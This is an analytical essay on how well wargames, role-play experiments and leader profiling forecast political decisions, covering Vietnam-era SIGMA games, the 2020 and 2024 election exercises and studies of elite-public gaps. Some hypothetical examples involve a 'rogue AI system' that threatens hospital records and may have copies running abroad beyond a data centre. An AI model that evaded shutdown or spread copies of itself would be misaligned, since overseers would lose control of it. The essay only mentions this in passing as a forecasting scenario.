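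The games before and after this one suggested a similar outcome. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, quote the 1962 team playing the communist side, which aimed to win "even though it might take years" while the Americans seemed to aim only at not losing. The director of a 1964 game judged that North Vietnam could probably withstand any air and commando raids South Vietnam could then carry out. But Schneider warned the Hoover panel that another hundred or two hundred runs might have led to very different outcomes. The ten games were also not fully independent tests, because the American teams kept trying the same strategy and most of the games assumed that a communist victory in Vietnam would spread to its neighbours.

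The forecast about Hanoi may have owed little to gaming. Some of the players on the communist side had commissioned or heard about interviews by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, with captured and defecting insurgents. RAND's researchers described a disciplined and highly motivated enemy, so the players may have acted on what they had already learned. Analysts who played no game reached similar conclusions. Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* describes CIA analysts who continually doubted that military pressure alone could win the war. The New York Times reported in its summary of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, that the bombing went ahead even though the intelligence agencies judged that it would not end Hanoi's support for the insurgents.

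The forecasts about Washington look even more striking. Ganz reports that in the games a major bombing campaign started in early spring 1965, and the real one began on 2 March. In the games, US Marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February, ten days before the real landing. The games also correctly predicted more than 500,000 American troops and huge protests at home.

These matches are weaker evidence than they seem. The April 1964 game was meant to test strategies that officials had already proposed, so bombing was part of it from the start. Some players were also advising the president on the same plans, and the control team, which wrote each new situation, may have chosen some of the dates. The players also sometimes underrated domestic politics. In 1966 the control team argued that public opinion might matter more than the American team had assumed.

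The players' own behaviour matched later events in a more telling way. Kempster quotes Robert Johnson, the State Department official who led the study that included the late-summer game. Johnson wrote that the game ended with the American team still bombing the North while the situation in the South "became worse than ever". The real government would also keep bombing the North for years while the situation in the South worsened.

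The games also contained events that nobody now cites. In the April 1964 game, Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's president, flew to New York in July wearing a simple peasant costume and showed the United Nations pictures of bombing victims, but he made no such trip in reality.

McCone and George Ball, the under-secretary of state, recorded that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing. Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was contemplating air strikes after a game had shown them to be ineffective. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to President Johnson, although Robert Johnson thought the president had probably read them. LeMay, Bundy and McNamara dismissed the games as biased. One complaint was that the games underrated air power, and McNamara thought they put human emotion above rational calculation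 of damage.

Even officials who believed the forecast had no good way to act on it. Robert Johnson's committee could not suggest another strategy that might have prevented a communist victory, and policymakers would not accept a negotiated settlement that they expected to lead to such a victory. According to Moyar, President Johnson also wanted to keep Vietnam out of the newspapers until after the election. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and also an official, later described the planning of spring 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise press the president to act. Schneider suspects that the games served this purpose too, by keeping the military chiefs busy.

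Johnson had largely decided to send more troops by the meetings of 21 and 22 July 1965, before that year's game began, and he announced the decision on 28 July. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* covers the game, which middle-ranking officials played from 26 to 30 July. Its director had planned to brief senior decision makers for a few hours but got only thirty minutes, and complained about this at length. The agency's *SIGMA I-66 Final Report* records that senior officials took part again in September 1966, but by then the question was how to get Hanoi to negotiate.

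Moyar argues that the games would have been more useful if they had explored more options, such as heavy bombing from the start or an invasion of the North. They mostly tested gradually increasing bombing, so LeMay could accept that gradual pressure had failed in the game and conclude that the United States should hit much harder.

### The election of 2020

The Transition Integrity Project's *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020) is a report on four games about that November's American election. Rosa Brooks, a former defence official, and the historian Nils Gilman had launched the project. In June 2020, 67 people played, including former governors, campaign staff and journalists. The report gives their backgrounds but not their names.

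Teams of two or three played the Trump campaign, the Biden campaign, each party's elected officials, the federal government, the media and the public. A team could attempt any move. The other teams argued about whether it would work, and the organisers decided with the help of dice. Each game began with a different election result. The table compares moves by the Trump side, including officials acting for it, with what happened after the real election.

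| In the games | November 2020 to January 2021 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed victory on the early count and tried to stop the counting of postal votes | Trump claimed victory on election night and called for the voting to stop | Close |
| Persuaded legislatures in Michigan and Pennsylvania to send rival electors | Trump pressed legislators in several states and none agreed, but Republicans in seven states signed unofficial certificates | Right attempt, wrong result |
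| Attorney General Barr moved to stop the count | Barr allowed fraud inquiries, then said they had found nothing that could have changed the result | Mostly wrong |
| Invoked the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops at home | Trump did not invoke it | Wrong |
| Pardoned allies, relatives and Trump himself | Trump pardoned allies, but not himself | Partial |
| Stayed in the White House until the Secret Service removed him | Trump left on the morning of 20 January | Wrong |

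The players were mostly right about what Trump would want, but they expected him to get more help than he did. In the games, Republican officials and political appointees usually did what he wanted. In reality, Barr, Vice-President Pence, Georgia's secretary of state and the legislators all refused him something important. A player can order an attorney general to seize ballots and count on a teammate to comply, while a real president may not give the order if he expects a refusal.

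All four games rightly treated the aftermath as a struggle that could last until January, with the joint session of Congress on 6 January as a turning point in three of them. The players also expected violence in the streets, but none of the game summaries includes a crowd storming the Capitol.

How accurate the games look depends on which one a reader compares with the real election. Biden won by about 4.5 percentage points and by 306 electoral votes to 232. The second game began with a clear Biden victory. The Trump team alleged fraud but never asked legislatures to override the vote, and it soon turned to pardons and business deals. In the fourth game, Biden led by less than one point, with 278 electoral votes, and the Trump team sought rival electors. The real national margin was closer to the second game, but the real president behaved more like the Trump of the fourth. A defender could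 reply that the deciding states were very close. Without a rule fixed in advance for choosing the comparison, a reader can treat either game as the forecast.

The organisers also encouraged both campaigns to pursue "plausible but aggressive actions", and Brooks wrote in an article excerpted on the Election Law Blog that the aim was to learn the worst that could happen. How often a disaster occurred in these games therefore does not show how likely it was in reality. According to the report, the teams' refusal to compromise may have come from the structure of the game. The report also acknowledges that the games had too few players representing individual states and left out legal strategy. Trump's side went on to file dozens of lawsuits.

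No one needed a game to foresee Trump's central choice. The organisers had launched the project in late 2019 because they feared that his administration might ignore or disrupt the election. Their list of press coverage includes an article from May 2020, before the games, about how he was casting doubt on the vote. The games added detail about what he might try and how others might respond, and most of their mistakes were in that detail.

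Once published, the report became part of the conflict it described, because its opponents took its warning as evidence of a plot. In September 2020 the conservative group Judicial Watch issued a bulletin about it, *The Militant Left's Plan to Disrupt the 2020 Presidential Election* (2020). The report also urged journalists and officials to prepare the public for a slow count. If they took this advice, they somewhat changed the conditions that the players had simulated.

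### A second term, simulated in 2024

Brooks and Gilman ran five more exercises in May and June 2024 with the journalist Barton Gellman, who describes them in the Brennan Center's *How to Harden Our Defenses Against an Authoritarian President* (2024). There were 175 participants, about 35 in each game. Each game started with Trump having won a second term. Many participants knew their roles from experience. Peter Keisler, a former acting attorney general, played the attorney general, and Mark Hertling, a retired lieutenant general, played the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

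Nobody who played the president had done that job. Gellman reports that they were all Republicans or former Republicans, including one former party leader. In The New Republic's *I Helped Run "War Games" on Trump's Plans. They Were Not Reassuring*, Brooks explains that the organisers let players draw only on actions that Trump had said he supported. The table compares some of their moves with the real ones.

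| Simulated president | Trump, 2025 to early 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Pardoned all the "Jan. 6 patriots" | Granted clemency to about 1,500 people on his first day, mostly as full pardons | Close |
| Fired inspectors general | Fired about 17 of them in his first week | Close |
| Refused to spend money that Congress had approved | Froze foreign aid and other spending | Close |
| Fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs for questioning a troop deployment | Fired the chairman in February 2025, without such a confrontation | Same act, different circumstances |
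| Had Biden, his family and the 6 January committee investigated | Ordered an inquiry into Biden's aides, while prosecutors charged the former FBI director James Comey and others | Same kind of act, partly different targets |
| Invoked the Insurrection Act on Inauguration Day and demanded the National Guard of all 50 states | Took over part of California's Guard under another law in June 2025, and threatened in January 2026 to invoke the Act over protests in Minneapolis | Later and smaller |

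This record is better than the one from 2020, but the rule about public statements explains much of it. The Brennan Center's *The Democracy Futures Project*, the exercises' official page, confirms that the scenarios came from what Trump had said about his plans. A forecaster who predicted that he would do what he had promised would have made most of the same correct predictions without assembling 175 people. That forecaster would probably have been more accurate than the game on the biggest decision in the table, the use of troops on the first day.

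An exercise like this is more useful for predicting how other people will react, and the record on that is mixed. In one game, the attorney general replaced prosecutors who resisted bringing spurious charges. Something similar happened in September 2025, when the US attorney in eastern Virginia left under pressure and his successor obtained the charges against Comey within days. A judge threw out the charges in November because the successor's appointment was unlawful, and in December the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the Guard around Chicago. Those rulings fit less well with Brooks's conclusion, in The Bulwark's *Democracy Will Suffer a Relatively Quiet Death. We Simulated It*, that litigation was largely ineffective.

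In one exercise, Republican governors joined Democratic ones in resisting a call-up of the National Guard, but in August 2025 several Republican governors volunteered their troops for duty in Washington. In another, mass detention of migrants failed for lack of money and facilities. Congress provided about $45 billion for detention in July 2025, and the number of people held rose to a record, though it stayed far below the millions in the simulated plan. Brooks had concluded that Americans should worry a little less about mass detention and large deployments, and more about audits, investigations and dismissals. Her reassurance about detention and deployments looks weaker after these events. She was right about the other dangers, and Lawfare, a national security publication, describes two waves of removals of national security staff by early April 2025.

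The players also asked whether a Republican governor could send Guard troops into a neighbouring Democratic state, but they had no answer. In October 2025, Texas troops arrived in Illinois with the Texas governor's approval and over the Illinois governor's objections. The states are not neighbours and the troops were under federal control, but lawyers who had thought about the question in 2024 were better prepared. Raising such possibilities requires less accuracy than predicting a choice, and the exercises did it well.

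Some important events had no counterpart in the organisers' accounts. One was the creation of DOGE, a cost-cutting office, within hours of the inauguration, which Lawfare's *The Year That Was* (2025) lists among the year's most significant developments. The organisers also deliberately left ordinary policy out of the exercises. In a summer 2024 essay, the political scientist Daniel Drezner projected trade wars, a transatlantic rift and military adventures in Latin America without using a game. In *What I Got Wrong in 2025*, he writes that these forecasts held up well.

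Chance also decided some of the outcomes. When troops met protesters in one exercise, the controller rolled a pair of 20-sided dice to determine what happened, and the result was little bloodshed. Gellman comments that the next roll could have gone the other way. A different result might also have changed the simulated president's later choices, so a single run of each scenario shows only one of the many paths it could have taken.

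The organisers' accounts are too vague to score precisely. Brooks wrote in The Bulwark before the election that peaceful protests "often backfired", and in The New Republic after it that large protests "consistently backfired". Gellman describes a game in which organisers kept the protests peaceful. None of these accounts gives the number of protests or defines "backfired". David Rothkopf, who took part and wrote The New Republic's *Here's How President Trump Would Run Roughshod Over Our Democracy*, calls such exercises "art, not science". That description is fair, but it gives readers no way to tell a partial success from a failure.

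These articles also told Trump's opponents to recruit lawyers, win advance commitments from allies and prepare state governments. If some of them did so and the real opposition then performed better than the simulated one, the difference would look like an error in the simulation, even though the simulation had helped cause it.

### The games people remember

People usually bring up an old game after an event reminds them of it. In *America's Dark Future*, Galen (2024) described taking part in the Brennan Center exercises, then reposted the article a month into Trump's second term because too much of it was coming true. After the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, AlterNet reported that Ilan Goldenberg, a former official with long experience of games about Iran, thought Trump should have known how badly the war could go. Both may be right, but a player whose game had suggested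 the opposite outcome would have had little reason to write about it.

Other exercises from 2024 get much less attention. The Heritage Foundation (2024) describes a set from the political right, held that June, on threats to the election and the transfer of power. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Democracy on the Front Lines* covers exercises on the risk of civil unrest around the same election. Kamala Harris conceded the day after the vote, and the transfer was peaceful. Nobody therefore had a reason to call the exercises prophetic, but the outcome does not prove either set wrong, since a real risk may not materialise.

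If each of ten games has only a 20% chance of containing something that later looks prophetic, the chance that at least one of them will is 89%. Most reports of games contain dozens of moves, so the true chance for each game is probably higher. An impressive match found afterwards is therefore weak evidence unless someone also counts the games and moves that matched nothing.

The Hoover Institution's archive could allow such a count for older games. Schneider expected it to publish about 1,300 wargaming documents within a year, enough for a researcher to score whole series instead of selected examples. Some gaps will remain, since Schneider's team has been unable to find a SIGMA game that the Pentagon scheduled for 31 October 1963.

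## Do leaders decide as their stand-ins do?

The Pentagon could staff its SIGMA games with generals and the director of the CIA. Most organisers have to use whoever is available, and the role-players who forecast so well for Green and Armstrong were mostly students. Researchers can test directly whether the choice of player matters by giving the same decision to people who make such decisions for a living and to people who don't. Political scientists call any difference between the two groups' choices an elite-public gap. Their "elites" include politicians, civil servants, military officers and sometimes senior executives.

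In *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) gave a counterterrorism problem to military officers and then to students at an American public university. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, compared with fewer than 10% of the officers. A forecaster who used the students as stand-ins for the officers would have overestimated the chance of inaction more than threefold. The officers were also more inclined to satisfice, or settle for a good enough option, than to search for the best one.

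Mintz and colleagues conclude that using students to play national security officials may bias the results, although students could stand in for the public. Their experiment doesn't show whether students or military officers decide more like a president. Officers train to respond to threats, but a president also hears from lawyers, diplomats and campaign advisers, who may have reasons to wait.

### What experience changes

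*The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making* (Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor, 2013) makes the broadest case that experience matters. It lists 18 traits from psychology and economics that could affect political decisions, and presents evidence that experienced people differ from novices in six of them. Experienced people are less prone to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one welcomes an equal gain. They think further ahead in repeated games, better understand how other players reason, choose better rules of thumb and cooperate more, but they are also more overconfident.

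Much of this evidence comes from people who have never held political office. In one experiment, Swiss airline pilots and students played a game in which one player passes money to another, the sum grows on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. The pilots were more trusting than the students, but only when they knew they were playing with other pilots. Experience also transfers poorly from one task to another. World-class players of the board game Go easily beat novices at Go, but did only slightly better than novices at a similar game on the same board.

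A retired ambassador may therefore have less of an advantage in playing a president than her career suggests. She may also be too experienced for the part. Hafner-Burton and colleagues compare how the Bush administration handled crises with North Korea in 2002 and 2006. They class the president, the defence secretary, the secretary of state and the national security adviser as novices in 2002, because none had dealt much with North Korea. They argue that the later team signalled its intentions more effectively because most of its members had been through the first crisis, though they offer this as an illustration, not a test. A game that cast veteran negotiators as the 2002 team would have given that team more skill than it had.

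In *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law*, Hafner-Burton describes a comparison that did involve senior policymakers. She and her colleagues spent almost two years recruiting more than 100 Americans, including members of Congress, trade negotiators and company executives. These elites and a group of college students played a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds, a player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50, and so picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason that way picks 22, and so on towards zero. The elites were less likely than the students to choose without any strategy, but hardly anyone reasoned more than two steps ahead.

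The elites were also more patient on average. In twenty choices between $100 within thirty days and a larger sum within sixty, they chose to wait more often, although both groups varied widely. In questions about a trade agreement, they wanted to invite more countries to the talks and were keener to join. Students playing trade ministers might therefore reach too few agreements. Hafner-Burton suggests testing the available players for the trait that matters and keeping those who score like elites. This is simpler than matching whole personalities, as Hermann and Hermann tried to do for 1914, but the organiser has to know which trait matters.

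### The case that the gap is small

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer came close to the opposite conclusion in 2022. He pooled 162 comparisons from 26 studies in which elites and other people took part in the same experiment. Each measured how much a change in the scenario shifted each group's responses. The groups differed significantly in 39 comparisons (24%), but in only 19 (12%) after he corrected for the false positives expected from so many tests.

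This result is about how choices change with conditions, so it is compatible with the gap that Mintz and colleagues found, and their experiment is among the 26. Officers and students could react the same way to a change in the scenario even if officers were much more willing to act in every version.

In *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) found a weakness in Kertzer's result. They removed 23 comparisons that did not test a real political treatment, leaving 139. Only 28 of these treatments significantly affected the public, and only 30 significantly affected the elites. If a change in the scenario affects neither group, the two will seem to respond alike, but the match is uninformative. The groups differed on 43% of the 28 treatments that affected the public and 63% of the 30 that affected the elites.

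Those two percentages are probably too high. Elite samples are small, so a treatment's effect often reaches significance in one only with help from chance, which also exaggerates the gap. Among treatments that really change people's choices, the share with a detectable gap is probably between 12% and 63%, a range too wide to be much help in deciding whom to invite to a game.

Guntermann and Lenz also found a correlation of 0.87 between the answers of elites and the public among people who had received no treatment. The groups therefore mostly agree about which proposals are more attractive. But two groups' answers can be highly correlated and still differ by a constant amount. If officers were 25 points keener on action than students in every scenario, the correlation would be perfect, but every forecast based on the students would be 25 points too low.

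*In “A League of Their Own?”* (2022), by the Dutch researchers Vis and Stolwijk, compares 211 elected local politicians with 260 university students, task by task. Both groups made the well-known mistake of judging a woman more likely to be both a bank employee and a feminist than to be a bank employee, which is impossible. The students made it slightly more often. Both groups also showed the reflection effect, meaning they preferred a sure gain to a gamble but a gamble to a sure loss. Describing the outcomes as losses made the students 33 percentage points more likely to gamble and the politicians 17 points more likely.

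The politicians did worse than the students on the task most like their own work. Vis and Stolwijk asked both groups to set a budget for dealing with either 23 or 53 people who were causing a nuisance. The students set aside more money for 53 people than for 23, but the politicians did not, even though both groups agreed that the budget should depend on the number. Vis and Stolwijk suggest that politicians may set budgets quickly because they do it routinely, while students have to think it through. Longer service and relevant expertise made no detectable difference to the biases they tested, but because of missing answers, the test of length of service included few politicians.

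Other experiments disagree about whether politicians are more or less rational than other people. *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (Linde and Vis, 2016) found that Dutch members of parliament departed from textbook rationality in the same direction as other people, but somewhat less. In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, politicians also appeared more rational than students. But *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) found that serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone to such errors as other people. The politicians were more likely to persist with a failing choice after putting money into it, and more likely to favor whichever policy the experimenters presented as the status quo.

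The two camps interpret the same evidence differently. Vis and Stolwijk treat the finding of differences in six of 18 traits as a sign that differences are the exception. Hafner-Burton and colleagues explain that there was no evidence either way for most traits, so the other twelve cannot count as similarities.

### Who becomes an elite

Where gaps exist, they may come from who reaches high office rather than what they learn there. Kertzer compared the foreign-policy opinions of 5,741 American elites and 20,479 members of the public in surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the groups ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. The elites tended to be older, better educated and male. If these differences explain most of the gap, an organiser who cannot recruit officials could do nearly as well with educated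 people of the right age.

An experiment in *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* (Scholten and Zhirkov, 2025) suggests that this would often fall short. In it, 985 American adults and 147 employees of the US State Department saw pairs of invented countries and chose which one it would be more justified to attack. The table shows how each feature of a country changed the chance that they would pick it, in percentage points.

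| Feature of the country | Public | State Department staff |
|---|---|---|
| US ally, compared with a non-ally | −5.9 | −21.4 |
| Democracy, compared with an autocracy | −3.3 | −15.9 |
| High trade with the US, compared with low | −0.6 | −7.6 |
| Mainly Christian, compared with mainly Muslim | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Strong military, compared with a weak one | +4.1 | −2.1 |

The two groups mostly leaned the same way, but the staff had much stronger preferences. Education explains only part of the difference. All the staff had been to college, compared with 46% of the public. Among college-educated members of the public, democracy reduced the chance of being picked by 5.4 points, so surveying only them would close about a sixth of the gap on democracy. Attention may explain some of the rest, since people who answer online surveys for small rewards may read less carefully than diplomats answering questions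 about their own field.

These experiments suggest that the gap between leaders and their stand-ins depends a good deal on the subject of the decision. Puzzles and simple lotteries, which require no political knowledge, tend to produce modest gaps in either direction. The gaps are larger when the task involves anticipating other people's moves or concerns something the elites deal with every day. There are exceptions, such as the budget for nuisance. Another comes from five experiments that Curtis Bram reported in 2025, in which local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party in power.

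### Why elite players still fall short

None of these studies has a sample of presidents or prime ministers. The Dutch politicians mostly sat on municipal councils, and the State Department employees had responded to an advertisement on LinkedIn. Even the members of Congress in Hafner-Burton's study had never run a country. Vis and Stolwijk note that politicians choose to enter politics and are then chosen by their parties and the voters. A head of government has been through more rounds of selection than a councillor. If each round favours people who take risks, for example, presidents will differ from citizens in this respect more than councillors do.

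An experiment also removes most of what a leader stands to lose. Linde and Vis found that when members of parliament judged whether they were winning or losing, votes seemed to matter more to them than policy, but their answers to a confidential survey can't lose them votes. Bram's politicians were as ready as anyone to entrench their party when they answered a questionnaire, yet in 2020 several officials refused to help a president of their own party stay in office. Those officials may have been unusual people, or they may have considered prosecutors, voters and their own reputations, which people answering a questionnaire don't have to worry about.

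*In Defense of Studying College Students* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, summarises an argument that critics of student samples should have to prove that students are a problem. It adds that experiments probably suffer more from failing to mimic real situations than from the kind of people who take part. If that is right, an organiser with a limited budget should spend it on realistic staffing, deadlines and penalties before famous players.

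*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) supports the point about staff. It finds that legislators seem to hold accurate beliefs about a policy by the time they vote on it, but attributes this to the institutions and procedures around them, not to any greater expertise or ability to learn than the public has. A former senator who plays alone, without hearings, aides or colleagues, lacks much of what made her votes well informed.

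Even if the real president played herself in a game, her choices might not predict her later decision well. Downes-Martin (2009), in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, cites research showing that people cannot reliably say how they would have decided with different information, even when they have an incentive to get it right. Players in a game have to do something very similar. He therefore recommends studying how players interpret information, and which options they reject and why, instead of treating their decisions as forecasts. That advice is hard to reconcile with Green and Armstrong's results, in which players' decisions were useful forecasts, perhaps because those players faced opponents in ordinary disputes, while Downes-Martin has in mind situations that nobody has experienced, such as nuclear war.

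### Knowing enough to play the part

A player can know enough to play a leader without resembling one, and the reverse is also possible. An AI engineer playing the president in the data-centre game would know whether cutting the power would stop the system, so she may choose better than a president who has to trust advisers. A former governor might share the president's instincts but not know that copies of the system could be running abroad.

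Ignorance is hard to detect because people who lack a skill often cannot tell that they lack it. Downes-Martin, who taught at the US Naval War College, bases this argument on work by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning. They found that people in the bottom quarter for competence tended to place themselves in the second-highest quarter. This is partly arithmetic, since people near the bottom who guess that they are about average have overrated themselves. But wargames produce starker examples. In one about new military concepts, several players claimed world-class expertise in twenty or more of them.

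The problem is worst for new subjects, which have few real experts. The organisers may believe they are learning how experts would use a new weapon when they are watching beginners. Casting someone as an expert could make this worse. *The expertise paradox* reports an experiment in which politicians became more self-confident after being led to see themselves as experts. A player given the role of cyber adviser may likewise become more confident without learning anything about computers.

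Downes-Martin proposes sending players the relevant documents in advance, asking them to rate their expertise and perhaps testing them online. He also recommends limiting each game to a few new ideas, bringing the same core players back for repeated games, and qualifying each team's moves according to what its members actually knew. These precautions suit a game about what a new weapon or policy could achieve, but in a forecast the players should know about as much as the real leaders and their advisers would. If a cabinet would barely understand a rogue AI system it had to confront, players who struggle with the subject may be better stand-ins than well-prepared ones.

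### Playing a foreign government

The difficulties grow when players act for another country. Wargamers usually call their own side Blue and the opponent Red, and Blue's compatriots often play Red. Downes-Martin doubts that enough people can think like decision makers from another culture. Exiles may have political agendas, and coming from a country does not make someone an expert on how its leaders decide. He asks how many disgruntled Americans understand the political and military culture of the United States. Few citizens know the foreign country well and can also get a security clearance, and the organisers have to take their interpretations on trust.

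People can misjudge others by assuming too much difference, as well as by assuming too much similarity (mirror-imaging), which is the more familiar worry. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) found that American foreign-policy elites consistently underestimate how much the public supports engagement with the world. These errors came mainly from a stereotype of the public as isolationist, and much less from elites projecting their own views onto the public. The study concerns Americans judging other Americans, so it is only indirect evidence about how they would play Chinese or Iranian leaders. Still, a player told not to assume that foreign leaders think like her may replace her own views with a caricature of theirs.

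The SIGMA games are more direct evidence that players can avoid mirror-imaging, since the Americans playing Hanoi correctly predicted its response to bombing. McNamara thought the games gave too little weight to rational calculation, but if he expected Hanoi to weigh damage as he would have, he was the one mirror-imaging. However, the games tested predictions about only one opponent, and some of the players knew it unusually well.

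A player who correctly judges what the citizens of an authoritarian country want could still be wrong about what their leader will choose. Scholten and Zhirkov point to research showing that the public in authoritarian countries, too, is reluctant to fight democracies. Yet authoritarian governments attack democracies as often as they attack one another.

Downes-Martin would have Red ignore its supposed cultural habits and be as dangerous as its forces allow, rather than try to forecast a foreign leader's moves. The organisers would record what Red meant by each move and what Blue thought it meant. Because the Blue players actually come from Blue's culture, their misreadings are worth studying even if no foreign leader would have made Red's moves. This works well for preparing Blue, but it doesn't predict what the foreign leader will do.

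### Correcting a game's result

An organiser who knows how stand-ins differ from elites can try to adjust for the difference. Suppose 200 students play the president in a new version of the data-centre game, in which the rogue system threatens the records of 600 hospitals. Cutting the power will certainly save the records of 200 hospitals. Seizing the data centres has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves none. Half the students read these outcomes described as hospitals saved, and 30% of them choose to seize the data centres. The other half read the same outcomes described as hospitals lost, and 60% choose to seize them, so the wording has shifted the students' choices by 30 points.

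The Dutch experiment offers a way to estimate how much the wording would sway politicians. Its wording shifted politicians' choices by 17 points and students' by 33, so the politicians' shift was 0.52 times the students'. Applying that ratio to the game's 30-point shift gives about 15 points. The Dutch politicians gambled more often than the students when facing gains and less often when facing losses, so both of the game's percentages should move towards the middle. If they move by equal amounts, the corrected figures are about 37% and 53%.

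The organiser could instead subtract the 16-point difference between the Dutch groups, which gives a shift of 14 points. The two methods agree here only because her students' shift of 30 points is close to the 33 points in the original experiment. If the wording had moved her students by 10 points, multiplying would give 5 and subtracting would give −6, which would mean the wording moves politicians in the opposite direction. One measured gap is not enough to determine which method is right.

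Both methods also assume that a president choosing between hospitals differs from students in the same way as Dutch councillors choosing between lotteries. Sheffer and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, since the politicians they tested were at least as susceptible as other people. If a president reacted 20% more strongly than students, the true shift would be 36 points, and the uncorrected estimate of 30 would be much closer than the corrected 15.

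Correcting the public's answers with a staff-public gap measured on a different question can be worse than making no correction, even when the participants are the same. In Scholten and Zhirkov's experiment, State Department staff reacted to democracy 4.9 times as strongly as the public did. An analyst who multiplied the public's reaction to military strength by that ratio would predict that a strong military makes the staff about 20 percentage points more likely to pick a country as the target. It actually made them 2 points less likely, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

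The surest way to learn the gap between students and elites on a particular decision is to give that decision to elites, but then the organiser no longer needs the students. A correction is most useful when several earlier experiments on similar decisions have found roughly the same gap. Without such experiments, the organiser of the hospital game would do better to report the students' 30-point shift uncorrected and add that one study of politicians suggests a president might react about half as strongly to the wording, while another suggests a reaction at least as strong as the students'.

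## Predicting a particular leader from a distance

An organiser who doubts that her stand-ins will decide as the leader would can study the leader instead. Analysts cannot give a foreign president a personality test, but they can draw on speeches, memoirs and the accounts of people who have negotiated with him or her. Some analysts score the leader's language by fixed rules, while others read everything available and write a profile.

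### Scoring what leaders say

Operational code analysis measures a leader's beliefs about conflict and control. *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders* (Dyson and Parent, 2017) traces it to Nathan Leites's work on how the Bolsheviks negotiated, which the political scientist Alexander George later reduced to ten questions. Five are about the political world, such as whether it is fundamentally hostile and how far anyone can control events. The other five are about methods, such as how to pursue goals and handle risk. Early profiles depended heavily on who wrote them, so Stephen Walker and his colleagues replaced the analyst's interpretation with counting.

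A coder, now usually a computer program, picks out each phrase in which somebody acts on or speaks to somebody else. It records whether the actor is the speaker's own side or another party, and scores the verb. Rewards score +3, promises +2 and support +1, while opposition scores −1, threats −2 and punishments −3. In Dyson and Parent's example, Vladimir Putin said of Chechnya in 2000, "We are using force against the bandits, not the people." The actor is "we", Putin's own side, and using force is a punishment, so the phrase scores −3.

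A leader's score for approach to politics is the share of the acts he attributes to his own side that are cooperative, minus the share that are hostile. Putin scores −1, the minimum, on that one sentence. Across more than a million words on foreign policy from 2000 to 2016, he scores 0.66, so 83% of the acts he attributed to his own side were cooperative. The same calculation for other people's acts measures a leader's view of the world. Putin scores 0.48, exactly the average for eleven mainstream leaders. Five leaders of "rogue" states average 0.15, so even they described more than half of other people's acts as cooperative, on average.

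Margaret Hermann, who had also helped run the 1914 simulation, developed leadership trait analysis. It scores seven traits: belief in one's ability to control events, need for power, self-confidence, conceptual complexity, distrust of others, bias towards one's own group, and concern for the task over relationships. Hermann prefers leaders' interview answers to their speeches because other people write most speeches, and she recommends using at least fifty answers of a hundred words or more. To measure conceptual complexity, the coder compares how often the leader uses words that allow for shades of grey, such as "possibly", with how often they use words that don't, such as "absolutely".

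### Whether the scores come before the choices

Putin's tone toward the West would not have warned an analyst that he was about to intervene in Ukraine in 2014. The score for how favorably he viewed the United States, the European Union and NATO fell from an average of 0.54 before that year to 0.22 from 2014 to 2016, but Dyson and Parent found that the shift came after the intervention. They infer that he was an opportunist who reacted to the fall of Ukraine's president and found his justification later. However, a leader planning a surprise would also have reason to keep his tone friendly, so the timing does not show whether he was improvising or following a plan.

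The score may lag because it partly measures what a government is already doing. Presidents talk about using force when they are at war and about being punished when they are under sanctions. Putin's sentence about the bandits may express a belief, but it also describes a war in progress.

Putin's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test, because it came five years after the profile. Dyson and Parent had called his beliefs broadly mainstream and thought it plausible to treat him as a partner on some issues and a rival on others. They had also written that he used violence when chaos loomed, but in 2022 he attacked after months of massing troops, and he was not reacting to any collapse of order in Kyiv. His overall score gave little warning of the invasion. His score towards the West gave more, since it was statistically indistinguishable from the rogue leaders' average,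 though that average rests on only five people. An analyst in 2021 would have had to know which score to trust.

Other studies do find that leaders' behaviour is consistent with their scores. *Democratic leaders and the democratic peace* (2006) reports that Tony Blair and Bill Clinton both held less cooperative beliefs towards non-democracies than towards democracies, and that their governments behaved accordingly during the Kosovo conflict. But that comparison was made after the conflict had ended. Such studies rarely give a hit rate like the 62% Green reported for role-play.

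In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel concluded that trait measures seldom correlate above about 0.3 with what people do in a particular situation. A correlation of 0.3 explains 9% of the variation in behaviour. Suppose that half of all presidents would seize the data centres, and that a trait correlates at 0.3 with the decision. About 65% of presidents in the top half for that trait would then seize them, compared with 35% of those in the bottom half. A forecaster who knew which half a president was in would be right about 65% of the time, instead of 50%.

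Simple biographical facts can also help, and they require no coding. Among more than 2,500 heads of state between 1875 and 2004, those who had served in the military but never seen combat were the most likely to start wars and armed disputes.

### Begin and Sadat before Camp David

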